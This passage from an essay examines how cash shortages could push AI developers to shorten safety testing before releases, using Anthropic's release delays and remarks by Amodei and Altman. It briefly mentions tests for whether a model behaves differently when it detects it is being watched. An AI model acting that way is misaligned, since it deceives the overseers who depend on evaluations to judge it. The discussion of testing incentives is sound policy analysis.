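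In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *The Checklist*, one researcher hopes for more than three years between AI that can replace top human experts and AI that is much smarter than people. In the earlier calculations, a two-year slowdown delayed progress by at most two years, and much of that delay could come before this period began.

### Pressure to release models sooner

Developers have delayed models at their own expense before. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude model and chose to keep testing it rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, and Amodei said it was "not totally clear-cut" whether he had been right.

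The November 2026 delay was much easier to afford. Anthropic announced it 11 days after its record share sale, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. If the next model would add $10 billion to yearly revenue, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.2 billion, or half a percent of the $236 billion Anthropic had after the listing.

Suppose a developer has $2 billion left, loses $1 billion a month, and needs a new model to win back customers. Another six weeks of testing would use up most of its cash. Its managers would be strongly tempted to stop testing early or to treat an ambiguous result as good enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that no competitive pressure on American companies should justify recklessness, according to Exame's *Podemos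 perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet had to follow that principle while running out of money.

As with safety research, managers would probably keep the tests customers care about and shorten others, such as checks on whether the model behaves differently when it detects that people are watching.

If a bust slowed every developer, delaying a release would also become less risky. A company may feel it has to hurry if it expects a rival to release a better model next month, but it can test for longer if it expects no serious competition for a year. That would help Alphabet more than a developer with two months of cash, which would need the revenue even if it had no rivals.
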